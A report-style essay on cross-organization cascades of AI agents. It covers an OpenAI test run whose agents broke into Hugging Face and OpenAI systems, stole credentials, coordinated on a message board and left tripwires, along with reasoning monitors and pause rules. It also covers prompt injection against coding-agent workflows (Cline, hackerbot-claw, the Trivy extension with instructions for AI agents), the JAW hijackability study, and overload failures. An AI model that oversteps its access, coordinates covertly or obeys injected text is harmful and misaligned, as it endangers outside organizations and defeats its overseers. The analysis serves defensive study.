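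After such a page, the reported rule gives the safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June 27, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

OpenAI is also extending its plan for safety incidents to cover misbehaving agents. The new part will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around another company's security. It will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. In August, OpenAI was still building two further tools, one to stop a whole class of tests across the company and another to end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond.

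| Gap in 2026 | Length | Would the new rules have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| First alert (June 27) to server shutdown (July 5) | 8 days | Probably to about an hour, unless staff had dismissed the alert as normal test behaviour |
| Agents back on the internet (July 8) to break-in (July 11) | 3 days, 4.5 hours | Yes, if the new monitors work as OpenAI says. The pause would have come before the break-in |
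| Break-in (July 11) to OpenAI's next alert (July 19) | 8 days, 7 hours | Only through the monitors, because the 30-minute rule needs an alert to start it |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (July 16) to the companies finding the connection (July 20) | 4 days | Hardly |
| Alert (July 19, 12:03) to first stopped runs (17:37) | 5 hours, 34 minutes | Yes, to about 30 minutes, if the rule covers alerts from ordinary security tools |

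The last gap, between the alert and the first stopped runs on July 19, was short, but the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. In that time they read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, took full control of a machine and created an administrator account. They did all of this after 12:33, when a 30-minute deadline would have expired. The deadline may not have applied, however, because the alert came from a security tool and OpenAI describes the rule only in connection with the monitors that read reasoning.

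The rule has no effect before an alert. Less than 3 percent of the eight and a half days between the break-in and the first stopped runs came after OpenAI's alert, so nearly all the possible improvement depends on the monitors. OpenAI says that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents inclined to falsify their commands showed no such inclination with their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim about an incident it already understood, and no outsider has published a check of it. OpenAI also gives no rate of false alarms, which matters because people who receive many pages may get used to clearing them quickly.

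The June case also shows how the rule could fail. The responders knew the alert was real but thought it harmless. Strictly, such an alert is not a false alarm, so the new rule should lead to a pause, but a tired engineer could easily classify it as one because a hacking test is expected to involve hacking. The July 7 restart raises a related problem. Naming the person who approves a restart helps only if that person hears about the message board, and OpenAI has not published conditions that a restart must meet.

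The plan would have made the least difference in the four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It specifies who coordinates notification once OpenAI knows that outsiders are affected, but it does not require OpenAI to search its own logs when another company reports an attack by unidentified agents. Such a search on July 16 could have found the many Hugging Face credentials on the message board.

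### How far was this a cascade?

Inside OpenAI, the attack spread much like a cascade. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Early on July 11, when one agent posted a working method for getting data out of Hugging Face, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Within hours, more than 90 percent were. Of the agents already established on the board, 533 were active during this period. A message that reaches 533 readers has a branching number of about 5 if only one in 100 of them acts on it and passes it on.

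The links to other organizations were different. A dataset worker processed an upload and returned data to the agents, and the relays forwarded requests and returned the results. In nearly every case, an agent at OpenAI then had to choose the next step, so the chain kept returning to OpenAI instead of spreading from one outside company to the next. If OpenAI had ended every run on July 11, the program on Hugging Face's workers would have kept checking for commands every five seconds and found none. In the hinge example, by contrast, the pricing bot and the other customers' agents needed no further input from the furniture maker.

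The attack slowed but continued after a large share of the agents stopped at once, at about 01:30 on July 12. These included all 11 that the researchers had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not find out what it was. The number of actions fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 on July 12, though the agents were also putting less effort into the attack because they had found nothing about the scorer. The remaining agents still had the board and the stolen credentials. They downloaded a large private file on the afternoon of July 12 and copied Hugging Face's source code the following night.

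The agents also set up tripwires that sent information to the board after the agent that set them had finished its run. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that the July attackers had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Ending the first agents' runs had not removed what later agents needed to carry on, but this too happened within one company.

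The incident was therefore mostly an intrusion by many agents from one organization, with short automated chains at others. It could have become a true cascade through Hugging Face's software releases. The agents had gained the ability to change Hugging Face's source code, and many companies' systems download its packages automatically. If the agents had altered a package, those systems would have kept installing it after OpenAI had ended every run. Hugging Face checked its published packages and found them clean.

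## Code hosts and package registries: one bot's output runs in another's pipeline

Hugging Face's packages turned out to be clean, but earlier in 2026 attackers got altered software into other projects' releases, and machines at many organizations installed it automatically. The platforms removed most of the altered versions within hours, but stolen credentials stayed valid for much longer, and the attackers used them to publish again days or weeks later.

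### From a stranger's comment to thousands of machines

A code host is a website where developers keep a program's source code and discuss it. On GitHub, the best-known one, anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a problem or a "pull request" to propose a change to the code. A package registry distributes finished software, in units called packages, to other developers' machines. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript.

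Automated workflows connect the two kinds of platform, and a chain that starts with a stranger has four steps:

1. The stranger opens an issue or a pull request.
2. This starts a workflow in the project's account, such as one that tests the change or sorts the issue. Some workflows pass the text to an AI agent.
3. The project's release workflow, or anyone who holds its publishing credential, uploads a new version to a registry.
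4. Other organizations' machines fetch the new version the next time they build or update their own software.

An outsider's text should never get from step 2 to step 3. In the attacks below, outsiders got text or code into a workflow that had access to credentials, and somebody then used those credentials to publish.

Bots with different owners can trigger each other more easily on code hosts and package registries than almost anywhere else. The furniture maker in the hinge example needed an account with its supplier, but open-source projects invite issues from strangers. The project also passes on code, which the receiving machine runs, whereas a pricing bot only reads a number. The machine that installs a package often holds the credentials for publishing another one, so step 4 can start a new chain.

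According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models from many providers, is installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. Between 40 and 50 percent of these installations are "unpinned", meaning that they don't specify a particular version and so get the newest.

Many reusable components for AI workflows on GitHub have no explicit setting for who can trigger them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,033 such components, called "Actions", that were listed or described as AI-assisted. Only 21 had the setting. About 300 of the 1,033 turned out not to use a language model, and a project can add its own check elsewhere in the workflow, so the missing setting is not a flaw in itself.

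### Cline's issue sorter

Cline makes a coding agent. On December 21, 2025, the company added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, read new issues on GitHub. Any GitHub user could start the workflow, and Claude could run commands on the machine hosting the workflow. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, describes what happened next.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the danger on January 1, but Cline did not act. When he made it public on February 9, Cline took the workflow down within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token (a password for programs). Staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page because the page did not list the exposed one.

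At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. By 11:23 a.m. Cline had published a clean version, marked the bad one as deprecated and revoked the right token. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* repeats the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of machines is probably lower, since one machine can download a package several times.

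The evidence that one AI agent caused the installation of another is incomplete. Rizwan explains how an outsider could have used Claude to get the publishing credentials, but doesn't document that anyone did. A person probably published the bad version, and npm's ordinary installation program then installed the second agent.

Cline stopped the distribution on its own, and it could have done so six weeks earlier by acting on Khan's report. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users who already had it needed to remove it separately. Deprecating a version on npm adds a warning but does not prevent installation. Rizwan calls the impact low because the added program was harmless. That is fair, but whoever held the token could have added any other program just as easily.

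### hackerbot-claw and a stolen Trivy token

On February 21, four days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began looking for weak workflows in public projects. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) counted at least seven targets over ten days, including projects at Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. He writes in one place that the account ran its own code in "at least 4" projects and in another that it did so in "at least 6". Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks.

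The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory for open-source developers, also called the campaign autonomous, but Datadog wrote only that the attacker "claimed" to be an AI agent. There are signs that a person was behind it. Pillar Security found that the account regularly fetched a private file, through which its owner could have steered it. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* quotes a developer of one of the targets, who believes the same attacker had used a different throwaway account about five hours earlier. Software probably did most of the repetitive work, but nobody has published logs that would show how much an AI agent decided.

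One of the attacks certainly targeted an AI agent. The ambient-code project used Claude to review proposed changes, and hackerbot-claw twice tried to persuade it to alter the project and approve the change. Claude recognized both attempts, refused and posted a warning. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. The project had also limited Claude to a few commands, none of which could change files, so the code would have been safe even if Claude had been persuaded.

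The attack on Trivy had the longest-lasting consequences. Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses, and many organizations run it automatically in their workflows. At 03:28 UTC on February 28, a pull request from hackerbot-claw started one of Trivy's own workflows, and 19 minutes later the attacker was using a stolen token to change Trivy's code. The attacker then made the project private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a tampered extension for a code editor.

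The extension carried instructions for AI agents on its users' computers. The blogger Stéphane Robert reports that it stayed available for about 34 hours, until a former Aqua employee revoked the token used to publish it. Agents that followed the instructions would have created public repositories. Robert found none, so there is no sign that any agent followed the instructions.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Telnyx

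Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that some old ones still worked. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that Aqua replaced the credentials over a few days instead of all at once, so the attacker could have used a still-valid credential to read the new ones.

At 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attacker began releasing altered versions of Trivy and two Actions that install or run it. The altered versions collected credentials from each machine and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. The code contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua considers the attribution plausible but warns that the name could have been planted to mislead. The group's relationship to hackerbot-claw is unclear.

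Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38 UTC, just under three hours after it began. But by its own list, the altered Trivy program stayed available until 21:42 and one of the Actions until 05:40 the next morning. On March 22 the attacker got back in and published two more bad versions on Docker Hub, a registry for ready-made software containers. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) puts the removal of the bad versions there at about 08:00 UTC on March 23.

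LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline to check its own code. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a version and kept LiteLLM's publishing credentials in the same environment. On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, an altered version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, and a second followed soon after. Both contained code that stole credentials.

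PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. Dholakia and Jaff say the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more trustworthy because PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time down into stages. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of the exposure and also mentions 434,000 software pipelines. An AI system wrote that summary and it does not explain the count, so I would not rely on it. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a university's copy of the company's notice, says that LiteLLM's official container was safe because it pins its packages.

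On March 27 the attackers published an altered version of a package from Telnyx, a communications company. PyPI traces both this release and the LiteLLM one to credentials exposed through Trivy. Akamai (2026) lists another victim, Checkmarx's scanner KICS, on March 23.

| Link | Date in 2026 | Who or what made it |
|---|---|---|
| An account sends a pull request to Trivy | February 28 | A self-described AI agent, with an unknown amount of human direction |
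| Trivy's workflow runs and exposes a token | February 28 | Ordinary automation |
| Altered versions of Trivy appear | March 19 | Probably a person, who set off Trivy's own release automation |
| LiteLLM's pipeline runs the altered Trivy | By March 24 | Ordinary automation |
| Altered versions of LiteLLM appear | March 24 | Probably a person with stolen credentials |
| Other organizations' machines install them | March 24 | Mostly ordinary automation |
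| An altered Telnyx package appears | March 27 | Probably a person with stolen credentials |

Ordinary automation spread the attack widely, but people seem to have chosen each new target. The attack therefore moved slowly between packages, taking five days to get from Trivy to LiteLLM and three more to reach Telnyx, which left time to warn others. An AI agent that tried each stolen credential as soon as it arrived could cut those days to minutes.

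No single organization could stop the whole chain. Aqua, Docker and PyPI each removed the copies they controlled, and LiteLLM paused releases until a clean version came out on March 30, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Stolen credentials kept working until their owners replaced them. On some developers' machines, the altered Trivy had also left a program that kept checking for new commands, and Aqua told users to find and delete it themselves.

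### What the count of 4,174 hijackable workflows means

These incidents involved a handful of projects. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many other workflows an outsider could hijack through their AI agents. They collected 112,568 GitHub workflows from projects updated in the year before March 2026, and 9,154 templates for n8n, another automation service.

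Their tool, JAW, first checked each workflow's code to see whether an outsider's text could reach an AI agent. If so, JAW ran a copy of the workflow in a private test project with fake passwords and recorded the agent's input and the tools it could use. A language model then wrote and revised attack texts. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if there was concrete evidence, such as a fake password appearing where an outsider could read it.

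JAW succeeded with eight n8n templates and 4,174 GitHub workflows, or 3.7 percent of the GitHub workflows collected. Most of the collected workflows presumably contain no AI agent, so the share among those that do must be higher.

The number does not show that anyone attacked these workflows, or how many of them could publish a package. A workflow that leaks only the password for a language model may cost its owner money, but it gives an attacker no way to reach the owner's users. The count also includes settings in which the attack works only after a project member starts the agent. The researchers chose the permissions and fake passwords in their test copies, and the real projects may have different permissions and passwords.

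The 4,174 cases involve just 15 widely used Actions, so the developers of a few Actions could protect many projects with one repair each. But one new flaw in a popular Action could expose thousands of workflows on the same day.

Wang and colleagues got a much smaller number. They traced how text moved through 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted Actions, flagged 519, and confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions. The two teams collected and tested workflows differently, which may explain much of the eightfold difference. At a minimum, hundreds of projects had the first half of the chain in place.

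Fendley and colleagues recommend that projects let only authorized users start an agent, or have a maintainer approve outside text before an agent with credentials reads it. This would stop a cascade at its first step, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of an issue sorter, which is to save the maintainer from reading every issue. Giving the agent no valuable credentials seems better where the task allows it, and Cline says any such automation will be read-only in future.

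### How fast can a registry quarantine a package?

A rate limit would not have stopped these attacks, because one or two uploads were enough. Registries rely on quarantine instead, which is delayed mostly because people first have to notice that something is wrong.

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
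| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

(PyPI's figures, whose parts do not quite add up for LiteLLM because of rounding.)

PyPI staff quarantined LiteLLM after receiving 13 reports from users, whereas PyPI's system quarantined Telnyx automatically. The system gives extra weight to reports from people PyPI trusts, and it quarantines a package without a staff decision once the reports carry enough weight. The Telnyx quarantine still took longer, perhaps because the package was less popular and fewer people were looking at it.

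The altered LiteLLM versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute. If PyPI had quarantined them at the first report, it would have prevented a little under half of the 119,000 downloads. But if a registry acts on every report, anyone can block popular software with a false one, and a mistaken quarantine of LiteLLM could disrupt about 1,700 installations a minute. Weighting reports is therefore a sensible compromise.

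### Revoking every credential at once

Cline and Aqua were both right to revoke credentials, but both left part of the access in place. Cline has since changed its procedure so that staff test whether the old credential still works instead of trusting a management page. Aqua's case calls for a harder change, revoking all related credentials together before creating new ones. Workflows that depend on them then fail until someone repairs the connections, which makes it strongly tempting to replace the credentials one by one.

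PyPI recommends avoiding long-lived credentials. Under its Trusted Publishers scheme, a release workflow gets a credential that expires soon after use, so a stolen copy quickly stops working. LiteLLM and Telnyx have adopted the scheme. It doesn't help if the attacker can start the real release workflow, as happened with Trivy, because the workflow then gets a fresh credential. PyPI therefore also suggests that a person review each release before it goes out.

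Stolen credentials let attackers turn one malicious package into several. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing credentials from developers' machines, attackers use them to alter those developers' packages, and the altered packages steal more credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on a later attack reports that one coordinated campaign in May published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages.

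### What a waiting period does to the branching number

Organizations that install packages can protect themselves without knowing anything about the attacker. They can set their installers to ignore any version younger than, for example, three days. Developers call this a "dependency cooldown". The Python installer uv already had this setting when PyPI published its report, and pip, the standard installer, was about to get it.

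Each altered package counts as one action in the branching number, R. If one in 40,000 of LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads yielded a credential that led to another altered package, R would be about 3 and the attack would grow. That rate is invented, since nobody has measured the real one.

A machine with a three-day wait never installs a version that the registry removes after two and a half hours. If a share c of installations has such a wait, R falls to 3 × (1 − c). The last column below is for the case where one bad version in 20 goes unnoticed for more than three days and then reaches the waiting machines as well.

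| Share of installations with a three-day wait | R if registries remove every bad version in time | R if 1 in 20 stays up longer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1.01 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| All | 0 | 0.15 |

The wait has to be longer than the usual detection time. If every machine had waited only one hour, they could still have installed the altered LiteLLM during 92 of the 152 minutes it was available, and R would have been about 1.8.

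If everyone waited three days before installing a new version, malware could take longer to detect, because some of the people who report it do so after installing it. PyPI also works with security researchers who scan new uploads and can find malware before any user installs it. A universal wait would therefore depend heavily on those researchers finding bad versions within the three days.

Waiting periods also work only if the registry's upload date reflects the real age of the code. On March 19 the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 existing version labels of a Trivy Action, so workflows that used an old, familiar label got new code. To prevent this, an organization has to pin each Action to the digital fingerprint of its exact content.

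### The cost when the new version is a security fix

Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in a popular package, and each day they break into 2 percent of the machines that still have it. The developers publish a fix on Monday at noon. If 10,000 machines wait three days to install it, they stay exposed until Thursday at noon, and the criminals break into about 590 of them in the meantime.

| Waiting period | Bad versions it would have kept out | Machines lost while waiting for the fix |
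|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | LiteLLM and Telnyx | about 34 |
| 1 day | LiteLLM, Telnyx and Cline | 200 |
| 3 days | LiteLLM, Telnyx and Cline | about 590 |
| 7 days | LiteLLM, Telnyx and Cline | about 1,320 |

In these three cases, waiting one day would have given as much protection as waiting three. But three cases are few, and a bad version of an obscure package could easily go unnoticed over a weekend, so the three-day wait in PyPI's example is reasonable for a machine that can get urgent fixes another way.

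Exempting security fixes from the wait removes most of its downside. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates to developers, skip the wait for security updates by default, and a developer can also override it by hand for a single package. The exemption is safe only if someone other than the publisher decides what counts as a security fix. Otherwise an attacker with a stolen credential could label the altered version a security fix, and the machines that were supposed to wait would install it at once.

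## Overloaded shared services: the outages of November 2026 and what rate limits can do

In November 2026, Microsoft's e-mail service, US air traffic control and the bank JPMorgan Chase all had serious failures within five days. Some people suggested that a rush to install security fixes was the cause, and others suspected AI. In the two cases that the operators have explained in detail, the main problem was overload, and automatic reactions made it worse. Rate limits are a standard defence against overload, but they work less well against a cascade of agents.

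### Three failures in five days

Exchange Online, the e-mail service in Microsoft 365, began failing at 16:20 UTC on Thursday, November 12. The impact ended at 16:10 UTC the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic. Microsoft declared the incident resolved on November 14, which may be why press accounts give different end dates.

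Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) identifies the cause as a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers through which users reach Exchange Online. A software change in July had introduced the defect, but it did no visible harm for more than three months. Then three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak.

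When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the remaining servers, and more of them failed. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that nearly 14 percent of capacity was out of service at first and that, at worst, more than 80 percent of the North American servers were unresponsive. If traffic stays the same, each remaining server has 16 percent more work after 14 percent of servers are lost, and five times its original load after 80 percent are lost. Once North America had no capacity left, the system sent traffic to other regions and overloaded those too.

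Microsoft's explanation changed over the first week. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes an early statement in which Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, the company then attributed the missing 14 percent to an unrelated issue the day before. The final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

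The second failure hit the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13. Technicians were replacing a copper connection with fiber at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when a new router began flooding the network with connection attempts. Equipment that technicians had replaced about three weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also malfunctioned.

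The FAA reported 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. That is at most 250 a second, which most modern web services could handle, but it made the FAA's older equipment unstable. Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA halted departures nationwide. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

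The FAA and its network contractor, L3Harris, have given different accounts of what went wrong. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that on November 30 L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router and said the move from copper to fiber had made the problem worse. The next day the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install the router on October 21. *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (MPR News, 2026) quotes him as saying a technician "ultimately forced it through" on November 13, despite a flaw in the fiber line. Both accounts could be true, and both describe a flood of messages.

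JPMorgan Chase has explained much less. Its customers had trouble using its services on Monday, November 16. Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) reports that the bank blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) calls it a hardware bug in a data center. The bank's own explanation is the better evidence, but it doesn't establish what introduced the bug or whether overload played any part.

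None of the three was clearly a cross-organization cascade. The chains at Microsoft and the FAA each stayed within one organization's network, and outsiders mostly lost a service. For example, the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 returned errors. But the failures show how a shared service behaves when automated traffic exceeds its capacity.

### AI agents, rushed patches or ordinary overload?

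No published evidence shows that AI agents caused these outages. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing, but Walker found nothing that pointed to AI-assisted hacking. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tooling. *'It's not fine'* in the Los Angeles Times reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool had played no role. Operators have an interest in denying that AI was involved, but Microsoft and the FAA have described failures that could happen without an AI agent. Chase's explanation has too little detail to test.

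A second claim is that AI contributed indirectly, because AI models now find security flaws so quickly that organizations have to install many fixes at once, and some break things. Senator Mark Warner made this argument in general terms. In Forlini (2026), *'A failure of implementation'*, his spokesperson linked botched patches to the "banking outages" and to a failure at the National Security Agency (NSA). Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same.

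This evidence is second-hand, though the pressure to patch is real. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A bad patch would also be consistent with Chase's "software bug" and with the NSA's statement that its network had degraded during scheduled maintenance. A bad patch does not explain the FAA's failure, because technicians were replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued. Microsoft's defect arrived in a fix, but no one has shown that AI prompted that fix or that Microsoft rushed it.

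Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were ordinary cascading failures, "a decades-old phenomenon". She compared them to what happens when a traffic light breaks. Cars back up, drivers turn into side streets, and soon the whole area is jammed. Her explanation describes how a small fault grows, so it is compatible with the claim that a patch introduced the fault. It also fits well with the findings Microsoft and the FAA published later.

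Downdetector, which collects reports of outages, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the week to November 16, the most in a year. Some people thought so many failures in one week could not be a coincidence, but Downdetector counted only three major outages over 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

### Overload that outlives its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its original cause has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term for computer systems in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They distinguish the trigger, which pushes a system into overload, from the sustaining effect, which keeps it there.

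Suppose a booking service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 700. Each customer's program waits two seconds for an answer and then tries once more. The network fails for ten seconds. When it comes back, the service faces 700 new requests and up to 700 repeats every second, so a queue builds up. Soon every answer takes longer than two seconds, so every program gives up and sends its request again. The service is now working at full speed on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, and customers still get no answers even though the network is working again.

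To recover, the service needs fewer than 500 new requests a second, because 500 new requests and 500 repeats would use all its capacity. A service that normally gets 400 requests a second would therefore recover from the same fault by itself. At 700, it works well until a fault occurs, but then it can't recover by itself. Bronson and colleagues call this a vulnerable state and note that operators often choose to run in it because it is more efficient. In the example, keeping normal traffic below 500 requests a second would mean paying for twice the capacity needed on a normal day.

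Amazon's cloud had a failure of this kind on October 20, 2025. By Amazon's account, a fault in its database service disrupted a system that tracks the physical machines behind customers' rented servers. The database recovered at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. The tracking system then had so many machines to re-register that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. It recovered at 5:28 a.m., after engineers restricted incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

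*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) covers 22 such failures at 11 organizations. Repeated requests were the most common factor in prolonging them and played a part in more than half.

Microsoft's outage had a similar loop, although the original defect was still present. Waiting traffic swamped the servers that came back, and they failed again. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), engineers did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the start, that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a patch, restart it again and return it to use. They did this in groups and let the traffic back gradually.

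The monitoring may have made the loop worse. Kiến Thức's *Microsoft mất gần 24 giờ vì vòng lặp quá tải máy chủ*, a Vietnamese news report, cites Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who suggests that the overload also disrupted the servers' health checks. The system would then have removed servers that still worked. Kreps is analyzing the outage as an outsider, but this is a common danger in automatic failover, which switches traffic away from failed equipment.

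The FAA's overload was easier to end because it would stop once its source was blocked. L3Harris blocked the two sites, the FAA turned off the broadcasting function on the routers there, and the network stabilized. As a precaution, the FAA turned off the same function on about 60 similar routers. Finding and blocking the first agent would be enough to stop a cascade of agents that works this way, but in one that works like the booking service, it would not end the overload, and somebody would have to reduce the load from everyone else.

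### How one request becomes 64

Repeating a failed request is called a retry. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) shows how retries multiply when several layers of software each retry. Suppose a web page calls a front-end program, which calls a back-end program, which calls a database, and each of the three callers makes up to four attempts.

If the database is down, the back end tries it four times and then reports a failure to the front end. The front end calls the back end four times before reporting a failure to the web page, which also makes four attempts. One click can therefore cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. If each of *k* layers makes *a* attempts, the maximum is *aᵏ*.

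The maximum applies only if every attempt fails. If each attempt on the database fails with probability q, independently of the others, the average number of attempts is 1 + q + q² + … + q⁶³, or (1 − q⁶⁴)/(1 − q).

| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts per click |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | about 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

Retries become dangerous as the database gets close to collapse. In normal operation they add little load, only about a tenth at a failure rate of 10 percent.

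The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry, which reduces the maximum number of attempts from 64 to 4. Google also recommends a retry budget. If retries may make up at most 10 percent of a program's requests, even a complete failure raises its traffic by only about a tenth.

Software built around AI agents can easily have three layers of retries. The code that calls a tool may retry, the agent may then decide to try again, and a supervising program may restart the agent when the agent reports failure. An agent can also look for another service that does the same job. A fixed program would rarely do that, and no retry budget covers it unless the developer also counts requests to the new service.

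### Back-off, load shedding and software circuit breakers

Engineers have three other standard tools against this kind of overload. The first is back-off, in which a program waits longer after each failure, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8. Waiting alone does not help much if thousands of programs failed at the same moment, because they will all retry together. Each program should therefore add a random delay, known as jitter. If 10,000 programs all retry after exactly 16 seconds, the service gets 10,000 requests at once, but if each picks a random moment within those 16 seconds, the service gets about 625 a second.

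Back-off spreads requests out but doesn't remove them. If new requests keep arriving faster than the service can answer them, the queue will keep growing no matter how long clients wait before retrying.

In load shedding, the service deliberately refuses some requests. In the booking example, it could refuse 500 of the 1,400 requests each second and answer the other 900 within the two-second limit. Those 900 customers stop retrying, and the overload begins to shrink. Refusing a request must take much less work than answering it, and the service must refuse it before it has spent two seconds in the queue. The service also needs to prioritize requests, so that a hospital's message does not wait behind a newsletter.

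The third tool is the software circuit breaker, code on the caller's side that stops calling a failing service. It has three states:

1. While it is closed, calls go through normally and the breaker counts failures.
2. Once failures pass a threshold, it opens, and every call fails immediately without reaching the service.
3. After a set time, it lets a test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. Otherwise it stays open and waits again.

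Suppose 200 programs each call a service five times a second. With their breakers open and one test every 30 seconds, the service gets about 7 calls a second instead of 1,000. (The market circuit breakers that halt trading share the name, but an exchange operates them, whereas each caller runs its own software circuit breaker.)

For AI agents, the breaker has to be in ordinary code between the agent and its tools. An instruction to stop calling a failing service is not enough, as the agent Ash showed when it kept answering people after announcing that it was done.

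Back-off and breakers also depend on the callers, because a shared platform can recommend them but can't install them in other companies' software. Of these tools, the platform controls only load shedding, which Microsoft has made part of its repairs. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) adds that the company will partition its gateway capacity and create smaller failure zones, so that an overload stays in one part of the system. These measures are worth having whatever triggers the next overload. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* describes an earlier failure that Microsoft also blamed on high load during maintenance.

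### A fictional cascade in July 2028

Failover between companies could cause the same kind of overload as failover between Microsoft's servers. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's site Schneier on Security, opens with a fictional example. In July 2028, a minor bug disables a major internet provider. When their usual service fails, AI agents at many companies all rent servers from other clouds at once.

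AI agents at the other clouds interpret the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack. They lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Companies that own servers switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at power utilities start rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars lose their connection and pull over, blocking ambulances. Investors' agents try to profit from the confusion until the authorities close the markets.

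Each reaction would be reasonable if only one company reacted that way. Suppose cloud A carries 40 of 100 units of demand, and clouds B and C each carry 30 but could carry 40. When A fails, its customers need 40 units and only 20 are free. If each customer's agent asks both clouds for all the servers it needs, to be safe, they will request 80 units in total. B may then slow service to its existing customers to protect itself, and their agents will start looking for space at C.

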